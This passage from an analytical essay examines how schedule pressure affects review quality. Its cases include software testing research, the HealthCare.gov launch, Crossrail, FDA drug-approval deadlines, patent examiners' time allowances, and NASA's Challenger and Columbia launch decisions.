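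These results mainly concern speed and cost. Among the papers Kuutila and colleagues reviewed that used company data or experiments, nine found that time pressure improved efficiency, two of them only up to a point, and two found that it reduced it. Nine papers reported that quality declined and three that it improved, though two of those three results were far from statistically significant.

Time pressure seems to cause some kinds of defect more than others. At one telecoms company in the review, it was the root cause of 70% of the defects in which a programmer had used a wrong or inefficient method, but of only 17% of those in which a function was missing or did the wrong thing. A customer would probably notice a missing function sooner than an inefficient method.

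The company studies have two weaknesses. Managers may set tight dates for projects that already look easy, which would make pressure seem more helpful than it is. Defect counts include only the faults that somebody found, so a team that cut its testing may report fewer.

### Does all testing time matter?

Long test phases contain waste. Testers wait for equipment, repeat checks that have never failed and carry on because the plan gives them another week. Cutting some of this should do no harm, and there is experimental support for the idea. Kuutila and colleagues describe a study of manual testing by Mäntylä and Itkonen, in which hurried testers each found fewer defects but found more per hour. By combining the results of several hurried testers, a company could find roughly as many defects with 59% less effort, although someone would have to remove the duplicates.

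If the easy faults turn up first, a shorter test should find more faults per hour. For example, if each week of testing finds 30% of the remaining faults, ten weeks would leave 3% of the original faults, eight weeks would leave 6%, and two weeks would leave 49%. The two-week test would find faults more than twice as fast on average as the ten-week test. Giving up the last two weeks might be sensible if the remaining faults are minor, but the 8-week slip in the earlier example would leave almost half of the faults undetected.

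Managers can also divide some tests among more people, but extra testers cannot check how the parts work together until the parts exist. Time that looks idle may be useful. The review describes a large software company that added periods with no assigned tasks, when developers stopped coding to reflect and deal with unexpected problems. Teams with these periods kept to their schedules better.

### HealthCare.gov

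The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the US government to run a health insurance market for states that did not set up their own. It required coverage to begin by 1 January 2014, and officials chose to open the website, HealthCare.gov, on 1 October 2013. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which audits the health department, found that some staff wrongly believed the law required the October date. The main contractor, CGI Federal, did not ask for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the launch and the company expected a refusal.

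The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible for HealthCare.gov, spent much of the early period writing policy and was still changing the site's requirements in 2013. It received 18 documented warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. CGI Federal's system for creating accounts was fairly simple, but it arrived late, in July 2013, and CMS found 105 defects in it.

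CMS then increased its staff on the project from 51 to 111 about two months before launch. It postponed the Spanish-language site, the small-business marketplace and a tool for comparing plans without completing a full application. Testers never finished checking whether all the parts worked together, because the parts arrived too late. One technical official described the launch itself as a test and said CMS planned to fix problems afterwards.

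Security testing was incomplete as well. Federal guidelines require a senior official to accept the risk of running a computer system by signing an authorization to operate. According to the House Oversight Committee, whose leaders opposed the law, the agency's chief information security officer, Teresa Fryer, told congressional investigators that on 20 September she had recommended refusing the authorization. In a 27 September memo quoted by CBS News, officials wrote that the untested parts "exposed a level of uncertainty that can be deemed as a high risk".

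The agency's chief information officer normally signs these authorizations, but CMS leaders decided that someone more senior should sign this one. The agency's administrator, Marilyn Tavenner, signed a six-month authorization on condition that staff complete the security tests in that time. MPR News' *New security issues surface for health website* (2013) reported that three senior officials signed a separate page acknowledging that the planned precautions would not reduce the risk to the website itself on opening day.

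It is less clear how well the signers understood the risk. Henry Chao, one of the two officials who signed the memo recommending authorization, later said he had not drafted much of it and had not known about some of the risks, according to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013). InformationWeek's *HealthCare.gov Faced Security Risks, Feds Were Told* reported that the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said nobody had advised her to delay the launch.

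Five days before launch, limited tests showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and another contractor rushed to double the site's computing capacity. On 1 October, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The login system was the first bottleneck. Its developers had planned for less traffic because they mistakenly thought people could browse plans without an account. A test of the whole site might have exposed this kind of misunderstanding.

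CMS brought in outside engineers and reorganised the work. The site was functioning 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. The estimated value of six key contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million, though some of the increase came from added requirements rather than repairs. Tavenner had formally accepted a security risk, but users experienced a different failure. At the end of October, MPR News noted that nobody had reported a major security breach.

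The inspector general considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical cause, so the launch date was only part of the problem. But CMS leaders never formally discussed postponing it, though the agency had launched an earlier Medicare website three weeks late. For the second enrolment period, CMS delayed new features that were not ready.

### Crossrail

CMS could open a website with untested parts, and a company can release an AI model that has not been fully tested. London's Crossrail project, however, eventually had to postpone its opening, because a railway cannot carry passengers if its trains and signals do not work together.

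Crossrail, now the Elizabeth line, has 26 miles of new tunnels and trains that switch between three signalling systems. In 2010 its public sponsors and the company delivering it, Crossrail Ltd, agreed that the central section would open in December 2018. That date drove much of the company's decision-making, according to the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019). To meet it, Crossrail Ltd planned to install railway systems and finish stations at the same time, so a delay to one job could hold up several others.

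In early 2018 testers and construction workers began taking turns in the tunnels so that problems with the trains and signals could be found early. But the software was late, and the tests produced "few meaningful results". The construction workers lost time they needed to finish the railway. Crossrail Ltd also reduced its risk management staff that year because it expected to be done by December.

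The company had no realistic forecast to correct that belief. From 2015 its managers measured progress against a plan designed to make suppliers work faster, and the National Audit Office (2021) found that they still believed in the opening date after repeatedly missing milestones. They abandoned the date in August 2018, four months before the trains were due to run. The London Assembly's transport committee blamed an "obsession" with opening in December, according to the London Assembly's *Assembly response to NAO report on Crossrail* (2019).

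New managers announced an opening between October 2020 and March 2021, but missed that window too. The central section entered operational testing only in March 2021 and opened in May 2022, almost three and a half years late. Available funding grew from £14.8 billion in 2010 to £18.8 billion by May 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Crossrail progress update*.

The deadline accounts for only some of that increase. Crossrail Ltd had split the work into 36 main contracts and had to compensate contractors when others delayed them, and the pandemic interrupted construction in 2020. But the auditors found that the company had paid extra to speed up work for the planned December 2018 opening, and then had to keep contractors on longer when the railway could not open.

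## Review depth under a deadline: the evidence from drug approval

Drug approval in the United States comes closer to an experiment than HealthCare.gov or Crossrail, which each happened once and can't be rerun without an opening date. The FDA reviewed new drugs for two decades without binding time limits, then made hundreds of similar decisions under deadlines that began with a 1992 law. Every approval has a date, and public records show which drugs later left the market or needed stronger warnings.

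Reviewers can also meet these deadlines by rejecting a drug, so they should feel less pressure to approve than reviewers at an agency whose minister has announced an opening date.

### Fees, reviewers and deadlines

For years, the usual complaint about the FDA was that it took too long to review drugs, even those it eventually approved. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay a fee with each application. In exchange, the FDA would spend the money on staff and aim to decide 90% of applications on time. Standard applications got a 12-month deadline, which Congress shortened to 10 months in 1997. Priority drugs, which treat conditions that have no satisfactory alternative or improve significantly on existing treatments, got six months.

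The fee a company paid per application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Because the deadlines and extra reviewers were introduced together, it is hard to attribute what followed to either one alone.

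The FDA risked losing the fees if it missed its targets too often. The penalty for a single late drug was milder. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist behind the best-known studies of these deadlines, said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that the main harm was to the agency's reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups all comment when a deadline arrives. Once a drug is late, it can no longer count toward the annual target, and reviewers have less reason to hurry. If the deadlines matter, approvals should cluster just before them and become less frequent afterwards.

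### The 2008 study and its corrections

In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn checked whether drug approvals clustered just before the deadline. They used approval dates from 1950 to 2004 for new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. After the 1992 law, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to be approved in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after. Approvals did not cluster this way in the four decades before the law.

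They then found that drugs from the two-month cluster were three times as likely to leave the market and twice as likely to lose one or more dosage forms, often a company's first step in quietly retiring a drug. These drugs were also two to seven times as likely to receive a new boxed warning, the FDA's most severe label warning.

The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter conceded that his team had omitted four or five boxed warnings, but said in a 151-page memo that the agency had missed "a whole bunch". In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline later received a boxed warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

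The association remained, although the ratio fell from almost five to three. But these percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so it's not surprising that the two sides fought over individual records. If four of the 13 really belonged in the other group, say because someone had recorded the wrong date, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

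### The 2012 study and the FDA economists' reply

The later study by Carpenter and colleagues covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved, and compared it across periods, controlling for FDA staff size. In its sixth month of review, a priority drug was about 17 times as likely to be approved under the six-month deadline as a similar drug had been before the law. The ratio was only about 2 in the fourth month and 1.5 in the eighth.

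Standard drugs provide an even better test, because their deadline moved. Under the 12-month deadline, the ratio was 11.7 in the twelfth month and 0.4 in the tenth. Under the 10-month deadline it was 3.8 in the twelfth month and 7.8 in the tenth. It is difficult to think of anything except the deadline that would have moved the peak in this way. (Priority drugs also have a smaller peak in the ninth month, probably because the FDA can extend a review by three months when a company submits a major amendment late.)

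The safety analysis uses a smaller sample of 337 drugs from the deadline years. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved within two months of the deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of drugs already treating the condition, and the company's number of previous approvals. Near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts, but the increase in discontinued dosage forms was not statistically significant.

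The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals for those odds ratios of roughly 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The data favour some increase in risk but leave its size very uncertain.

A deadline could make a drug more dangerous by rushing decisions about its dose, approved uses and label warnings. Reviewers do much of this work in the last weeks. When the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff in 2003, some were concerned about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Staff also worried that they had too little time to consult the agency's outside advisory committees, which discuss labels as well as approval. In a sample of drugs from 1986 to 2006, Carpenter and colleagues found that committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs once there were deadlines. Within the deadline years, committees seemed to review near-deadline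 drugs least often, but this difference was significant in only one of two models.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, economists who had worked on the FDA's side of the dispute, replied in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data that still contained clear errors. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

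That is a serious objection, but the non-significant result is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless. The sample had so few safety problems that a real doubling of the risk could easily go undetected.

### Harder drugs or shallower reviews?

Much of the disagreement is about whether difficult drugs are more likely to be approved just before the deadline. Suppose that, of 100 drugs, 50 are simple and have a 2% chance of a serious problem later, and 50 are difficult and have a 10% chance, however carefully anyone reviews them. Reviewers approve 40 simple drugs and 10 difficult ones early, and the other 10 simple drugs and 40 difficult ones just before the deadline. Problems will then turn up in 3.6% of the early group and 8.4% of the late group. The late group's rate is more than twice as high even though reviewers didn't rush any of the drugs.

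Whether controls remove this effect depends on which ones a study uses. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA officials have pointed out that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk. The 2012 study controls for priority status, but it does not list a control for whether a drug already had a boxed warning at approval. The same officials found that drugs with such a warning were nearly four times as likely to get another one later.

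Controlling for the warnings on a drug's first label could hide part of the deadline's effect, because those warnings are a product of the review. If hurried reviewers leave out a warning that the agency has to add two years later, the deadline has caused some of its harm through the first label, and holding that label constant removes that harm from the estimate.

The evidence on advisory committees raises a similar problem. In 2008, Carpenter's team found that drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely than others to have gone to a committee, and took this as a sign that they were not unusually risky. The 2012 study treats a missing committee review as a sign of haste. Either interpretation is reasonable, but a low rate of committee reviews can't be strong evidence for both.

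Carpenter's side has some better answers to the objection that near-deadline drugs had a worse record because their applications were more difficult. These drugs were no more likely to be the first of their kind, or to treat diseases that put many people in hospital. Carpenter and colleagues also compared them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when difficult applications presumably took longer too, and reported that the results held up. If difficulty explained everything, drugs approved after the deadline should have the worst record of all. The main models in the 2012 study can't show whether they did, because they put early and late approvals into one comparison group.

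In a study of new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of others, after adjusting for other characteristics. Drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. A quick review is therefore not necessarily a sign of danger, and the quickest reviews may well be of the easy cases. These results give a little support to both sides of the debate over deadlines.

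Both explanations can be true. A 10-month limit has no effect on a review that would take seven. It affects the drugs that need longer, which are likely to be the ones that are hard to judge. Even if difficult drugs tend to be decided near the deadline, the deadline may be making their reviews worse.

In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This counts against the idea that the programme as a whole made drugs much more dangerous. But an average over all drugs would not show whether the extra staff improved most reviews while the deadline made a few worse.

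Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority status and an initial boxed warning predicted these later safety actions, while most other easily quantified review data did not. They concluded that reviewers might be unable to avoid these problems with the data they have. If that is right, reviewers would often have found nothing more in two extra months. The conclusion covers only easily quantified information, though, which leaves out such things as a hurried argument over a label's wording.

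### December, Thanksgiving and Lunar New Year

Difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach a 10-month deadline. The timing of Christmas doesn't depend on an application's difficulty, so it can help researchers separate the effects of time pressure from those of difficulty.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) uses drug approval dates from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals were also unusually common in the last ten days of a month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

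None of these dates carries a formal penalty, so they are closer to target dates than deadlines. Official schedules don't explain them, because each country has different review targets, which run from the day of submission, and the FDA's fiscal year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish pending reviews before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months, in both the United States and the EU, although the American estimate was barely statistically significant. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10% more reports each. Drugs approved in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reports, but drugs approved in the EU that week did not, which is consistent with an effect of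 the holiday.

Cohen and colleagues tested the obvious alternative explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or how they worked, and they had not been under review for unusually long. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for the holidays, since drugs with an expected decision date in December did no worse than others. The evidence is still limited because reviewers choose which files to finish before Christmas, and the researchers could not see when regulators rejected drugs. Adverse event reports also rise with the number of people taking a drug. Controlling for market size in the American data did not change the result, but such controls are imperfect.

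I would still give this study more weight than the earlier ones on causation. It suggests that reviewers let more problems through when they hurry to finish, even if the only reason for hurrying is an upcoming holiday.

I give much less weight to the estimate of deaths. Cohen and colleagues start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse reports per drug. A 20% increase adds roughly 18,500 reports, and about 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But a report records only someone's suspicion that a drug was responsible, and the calculation assumes that a slower review would have prevented all the extra deaths.

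### Patent examiners and the hours they get

A deadline is only a rough measure of how long a reviewer spends checking. The US Patent Office, unusually, allots each examiner a set number of hours per application and cuts that allowance by 10% to 15% with each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at one of the junior grades and 23.4 at the top grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used these promotions to measure how the same examiner's reviews change when they have less time.

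The study followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications. Within each technical group, supervisors generally assign applications at random, so newly promoted examiners should not get harder or easier ones. This removes most of the problem with the drug studies.

As their hours fell by about half, examiners granted between 9 and 19 percentage points more of their applications, depending on the method. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take a lot of time because the examiner has to piece together several older documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. The resulting patents seem to have been worse, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

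Promotion changes other things about a job, and Frakes and Wasserman checked the main ones. Greater experience doesn't explain the pattern, because the grant rate jumped when examiners reached the top grade and then drifted down as they stayed there. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, which could make examiners more lenient, but grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions that left supervision unchanged. This is good causal evidence that less time leads to less checking and more approvals. Calling the extra patents mistakes also assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

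The result doesn't apply directly to medicines. A patent examiner who can't state a reason for rejection must grant the patent, so running out of time makes approval more likely. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and works, so running out of time should make rejection more likely. Cohen and colleagues suggest three reasons why drug reviewers nonetheless lean toward approval when they hurry: people judge regulators partly by how many drugs they approve, rejected companies complain at once, and the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

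### What patients gain from speed

The deadlines were meant to get new drugs to patients sooner, and they did. The median approval time was 29 months in 1987 and fell to 17 months within two years of the 1992 law. The share of new drugs that reached Americans before patients in other countries rose from 2% or 3% in the 1980s to 60% by 1998. Saving a year matters a great deal to someone with a fatal illness. Strict review also has less visible drawbacks, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that it leaves patients with fewer new drugs in the future.

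If the revised 2008 figures are right and the deadline caused the whole difference, about one more out of every ten drugs approved near the deadline would later need a boxed warning or leave the market. Getting all ten to patients a year earlier could easily be worth that, especially since a drug with a boxed warning stays on sale and may keep helping people. Cohen and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a hurried review might do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious. Their data can't settle this because they include adverse effects but not the patients who got better.

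Reviewers could be given another month or two for the applications that need it without a return to the delays of 1987. Patients would wait that much longer, which would matter a lot for a vaccine in a pandemic, as with Covid-19, but little for another painkiller. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for the holiday rush, a "holding tank" in which drugs approved in late December get one more look in January.

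The FDA's deadlines clearly changed when reviewers made their decisions. They probably also made some reviews shallower, judging by the evidence from before holidays and from the patent office, but the direct evidence of harm rests on a couple of dozen drugs and on disputed controls. The evidence doesn't show that patients would have been better off without the 1992 law.

Relying on safety checks after approval would be risky. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reported no significant overall change in the time to the first safety action across 560 drugs, although some kinds of action came earlier.

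Carpenter recommends funding more reviewers and relying less on deadlines. In a mathematical model Carpenter had built with the doctoral student Justin Grimmer, doubling the penalty for lateness could increase the error fourfold or more. The FDA began to adhere less strictly to its review dates in 2008. But in April 2025 it cut about 3,500 jobs, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, which warned of slower reviews and weaker monitoring of drugs already in use. If such cuts reach the reviewers and the deadlines don't change, each reviewer will have fewer hours per drug, much as a newly promoted patent examiner has fewer hours per application.

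## Schedule pressure and the burden of proof: Challenger and Columbia

Patent reviews and drug reviews differ in who bears the burden of proof, and that side loses when nobody can prove their case. In a safety review, either managers must show that a system is safe enough to proceed, or engineers must show that it is unsafe in order to stop it.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. By January 1986, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without an accident. Even if its true failure rate were almost 12%, there would be a 5% chance of a record that good. Managers who had to show from flights alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 1% would need about 300 successes in a row. Engineers who had to show that it was above 1% would have no failures to point to. Neither group could prove its case, so the shuttle would fly only if the burden of proof fell on the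 engineers.

A launch date can reverse the burden of proof without anyone changing a rule. Months before launch, an unanswered question leads to more tests. The night before, someone has to decide whether to launch, and anyone who wants a delay has to justify it. Managers may then ask for firm data, which would be reasonable if engineers didn't need weeks to produce it.

### The launch rate NASA had promised

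NASA had promoted the shuttle as a way to make spaceflight routine and economical, which meant flying often. One early plan had a mission every week. In 1982 President Reagan declared that making the shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective" was the programme's first priority. By 1985 NASA had scheduled 15 flights for 1986 and was projecting 24 a year by 1990.

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, and even that pace strained its staff and equipment, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). Some contract employees at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. Spare parts were so scarce that, of the roughly 300 parts needed for Challenger's last flight, technicians had to take 45 from other shuttles.

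A flight rate is only loosely an executive-set deadline, but it produces a new launch date every few weeks. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January 1986, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Technicians inspected that mission's boosters after it landed, when the review was already over, and found erosion in a rubber seal called an O-ring.

### The teleconference

O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On 27 January engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that it would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past some of them and left soot that the engineer Roger Boisjoly described as "just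 like coal".

That evening Thiokol held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning and reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Mulloy later said the remark was taken out of context, and that his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

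Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. A senior executive then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave in, and Thiokol faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board.

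Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly described the same reversal. The formal rules had not changed. Thiokol still had to certify its boosters in writing, and Hardy had said he would defer to its judgement.

Marshall asked for proof the engineers did not have. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well O-rings sprang back into shape. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, which made temperature look less important.

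Thiokol could have made a stronger case from the flight records. The Rogers Commission later plotted O-ring damage against temperature, first for the damaged flights alone and then for all flights. The damaged flights alone show no obvious pattern. On the full plot, all four of the coldest launches had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is less than half a percent. The pattern was a good reason to wait for a warmer afternoon, though it doesn't prove that a launch at 26°F would fail.

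### What the Rogers Commission found

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Pressure from a customer differs from pressure from a deadline, although in this case the customer was displeased about a delay.

The Rogers Commission also blamed poor communication. Since July 1985, the O-ring problem had been a formal constraint on each launch, and Mulloy had waived that constraint six times in a row. The top shuttle officials did not know about the waivers or Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched had he known that Thiokol's engineers wanted a minimum temperature of 53°F. The commission noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

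After the accident, rumours spread that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address, due that evening. Everyone with a key role in the launch decision denied under oath that there had been outside pressure. Investigators found no plan for a live link with the crew during the speech, and NASA did not schedule such links in the first 48 hours of a flight. The commission concluded that NASA officials had decided to launch without outside intervention.

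This is good evidence that nobody telephoned with an order. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the launch rate, which could influence the people in the teleconference without any order. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and accepted that Congress and the administration had helped to create that pressure.

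### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that managers had not knowingly traded safety for schedule. Engineers first found an eroded O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no erosion, but they studied the damage, decided there was a margin of safety, and carried on. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 a damaged O-ring was an expected result, and Thiokol's engineers had approved many of the decisions that led to this.

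In Vaughan's account, production pressure had become part of what everyone at NASA considered reasonable, so managers could follow the rules and still make a terrible decision.

Both accounts predict that Challenger would launch, so other evidence is needed to choose between them. The erosion began when the shuttle was flying only a few times a year, which favours Vaughan. The day before the accident, managers called off the launch because of crosswinds, which also favours her account. They were willing to miss a date when the wind exceeded a written limit, but there was no such limit for the temperature of the joints. Mulloy's objection to inventing one overnight fits her account too, because it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to change an accepted practice.

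Lund's testimony is harder for Vaughan to explain. If the teleconference had been routine, Lund, who had dealt with Marshall for years, should not have found the roles switched. Mulloy's remark about April suggests that he was also thinking about how long the delay would be.

The House committee found some truth in both explanations. It saw years of poor technical decisions, more than bad communication, as the fundamental problem, but it also found that engineers had recognised the fault early enough to redesign the joint. NASA instead chose a 27-month programme of corrections and kept flying in the meantime. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, thought engineers often could not work fast enough to meet both the launch schedule and the original safety criteria, so people subtly altered the criteria. Vaughan's account explains well why the damage alarmed so few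 people, but the launch rate better explains why NASA did not stop flying while it looked for a solution.

### Columbia and 19 February 2004

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the heat shield on the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines schedule pressure that this time centered on a specific date. In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it. NASA staked its credibility on launching Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the station, on 19 February 2004. Managers thought the date was realistic when they approved it, and assumed they could postpone the launch if necessary.

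Delays then used up the spare time, but the date did not change. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch 10 shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Managers cut back some tests, ran more jobs in parallel and planned for people to work through the holidays. NASA headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the launch. In December, managers showed NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a slide that listed 19 March to 19 April as the most likely launch dates for Node 2 but kept 19 February as the target.

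Columbia's last mission did not go to the station, but it was still affected by the date. NASA planned to modify Columbia for station flights as soon as it returned, because the other available shuttles could not keep up. (Node 2 eventually launched in October 2007, and the station survived the delay.)

### From anomaly to action item

The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of them. Foam kept coming off, shuttles kept landing safely, and engineers and managers came to think of foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

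NASA's categories for problems in flight show how the burden of proof shifted. If managers classed an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", someone had to fix the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle, before the next launch. In 1992 NASA launched for the first time with a foam anomaly still unresolved. In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the shuttle's external tank and dented a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia. The group that studied launch photographs recommended classing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as managers had done every time they knew of foam loss from that spot. Managers instead assigned an "action", which did not have to be finished before the next flight, and eventually moved its due date until after Columbia's mission.

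So the rule for anomalies still put the burden on those who wanted to fly, but it no longer applied to the foam. At the next flight's readiness review, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same place. The board found that foam had come off there on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about 10%. Linda Ham attended the review and did not challenge the reasoning for flying. She later chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, and while Columbia was in orbit she called that reasoning "lousy" in an email.

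After debris struck Columbia's wing, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers wanted to know who had a "mandatory requirement" for them. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, but could not get them without first showing that it might be dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had required engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, much as Marshall had in 1986. On a 1988 mission, by contrast, mission control promptly asked the crew to inspect their shuttle after a debris strike.

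This may have deprived the crew of their only chance of rescue. NASA later worked out that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached them in time if managers had known for certain about the damage within the first week, although everything would have had to go right.

NASA had been getting used to foam for 20 years, so the launch date can't explain most of this, but it may help explain the decision in October 2002. If NASA had held the next flight past early December, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and Node 2 would have been late. The board thought the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. That wording seems about right, because we can't tell from a single meeting how much was due to the date and how much to habit.

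### Managers who saw no pressure

The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, told Congress that every senior manager the investigators asked had denied any schedule pressure, while the people working on the shuttle all said it was enormous. The exchange is in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the record of a hearing on 4 September.

Both groups could have been sincere. A manager who asks every month how many spare days remain may consider this ordinary management, while a technician who has to work over Christmas to find those days will feel pressured. The board sided with the workers, with good reason. Although they were speaking after the accident, when the schedule was an obvious thing to blame, the briefing slides date from before it, and more than half of them were typically about the time remaining before Node 2.

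Gehman also told the committee that schedule pressure was one of several bad habits that had crept into NASA, along with a tendency to overlook small warnings. He said the board did not think schedule pressure had caused the accident. The board thought aggressive schedules were often a sign of a healthy institution, as long as someone kept track of the risks people took to meet them.

### What two accidents can show

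Investigators studied these flights because they ended in disaster. The flights just before Columbia's last one were under the same Node 2 deadline, and their crews came home. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on six earlier flights, all of which landed safely. NASA was flying with more than 3,200 waivers of its requirements, over 1,000 of which nobody had reviewed in a decade, according to the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert. With that many waivers, investigators could expect to find one in the history of almost any shuttle accident.

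Two accidents are too few to show whether pressured flights were more dangerous. The shuttle had flown 113 times by the end of Columbia's last mission. Suppose someone had rated the pressure on every flight, without knowing how it ended, and found it severe on 60, including both that ended in disaster. If pressure had no effect, the chance of both accidents falling among those 60 would still be 28%. If the pressure had been severe on only 28 flights, including those two, the chance would be 6%, which is more suggestive but still not conclusive.

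The inquiries provide much stronger evidence about mechanism. Documents and sworn testimony show who asked for proof, what evidence the engineers had, and who never heard about it. Investigators could also compare decisions within the same programme, such as the crosswind delay with the O-ring launch, or the October 2002 foam loss with earlier ones. These comparisons show that a demand for proof of danger can lead managers to reject a well-founded warning. Because commissions are appointed after accidents and not after safe flights, the inquiries can't show how often this happens, or how often managers under the same pressure listened and delayed a launch.

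NASA's engineers had the same problem with the O-rings. The link between low temperatures and O-ring damage was hard to see until someone included the flights without damage. A similar study of deadlines would need to include successful projects as well as failed ones.

### A technical authority outside the schedule

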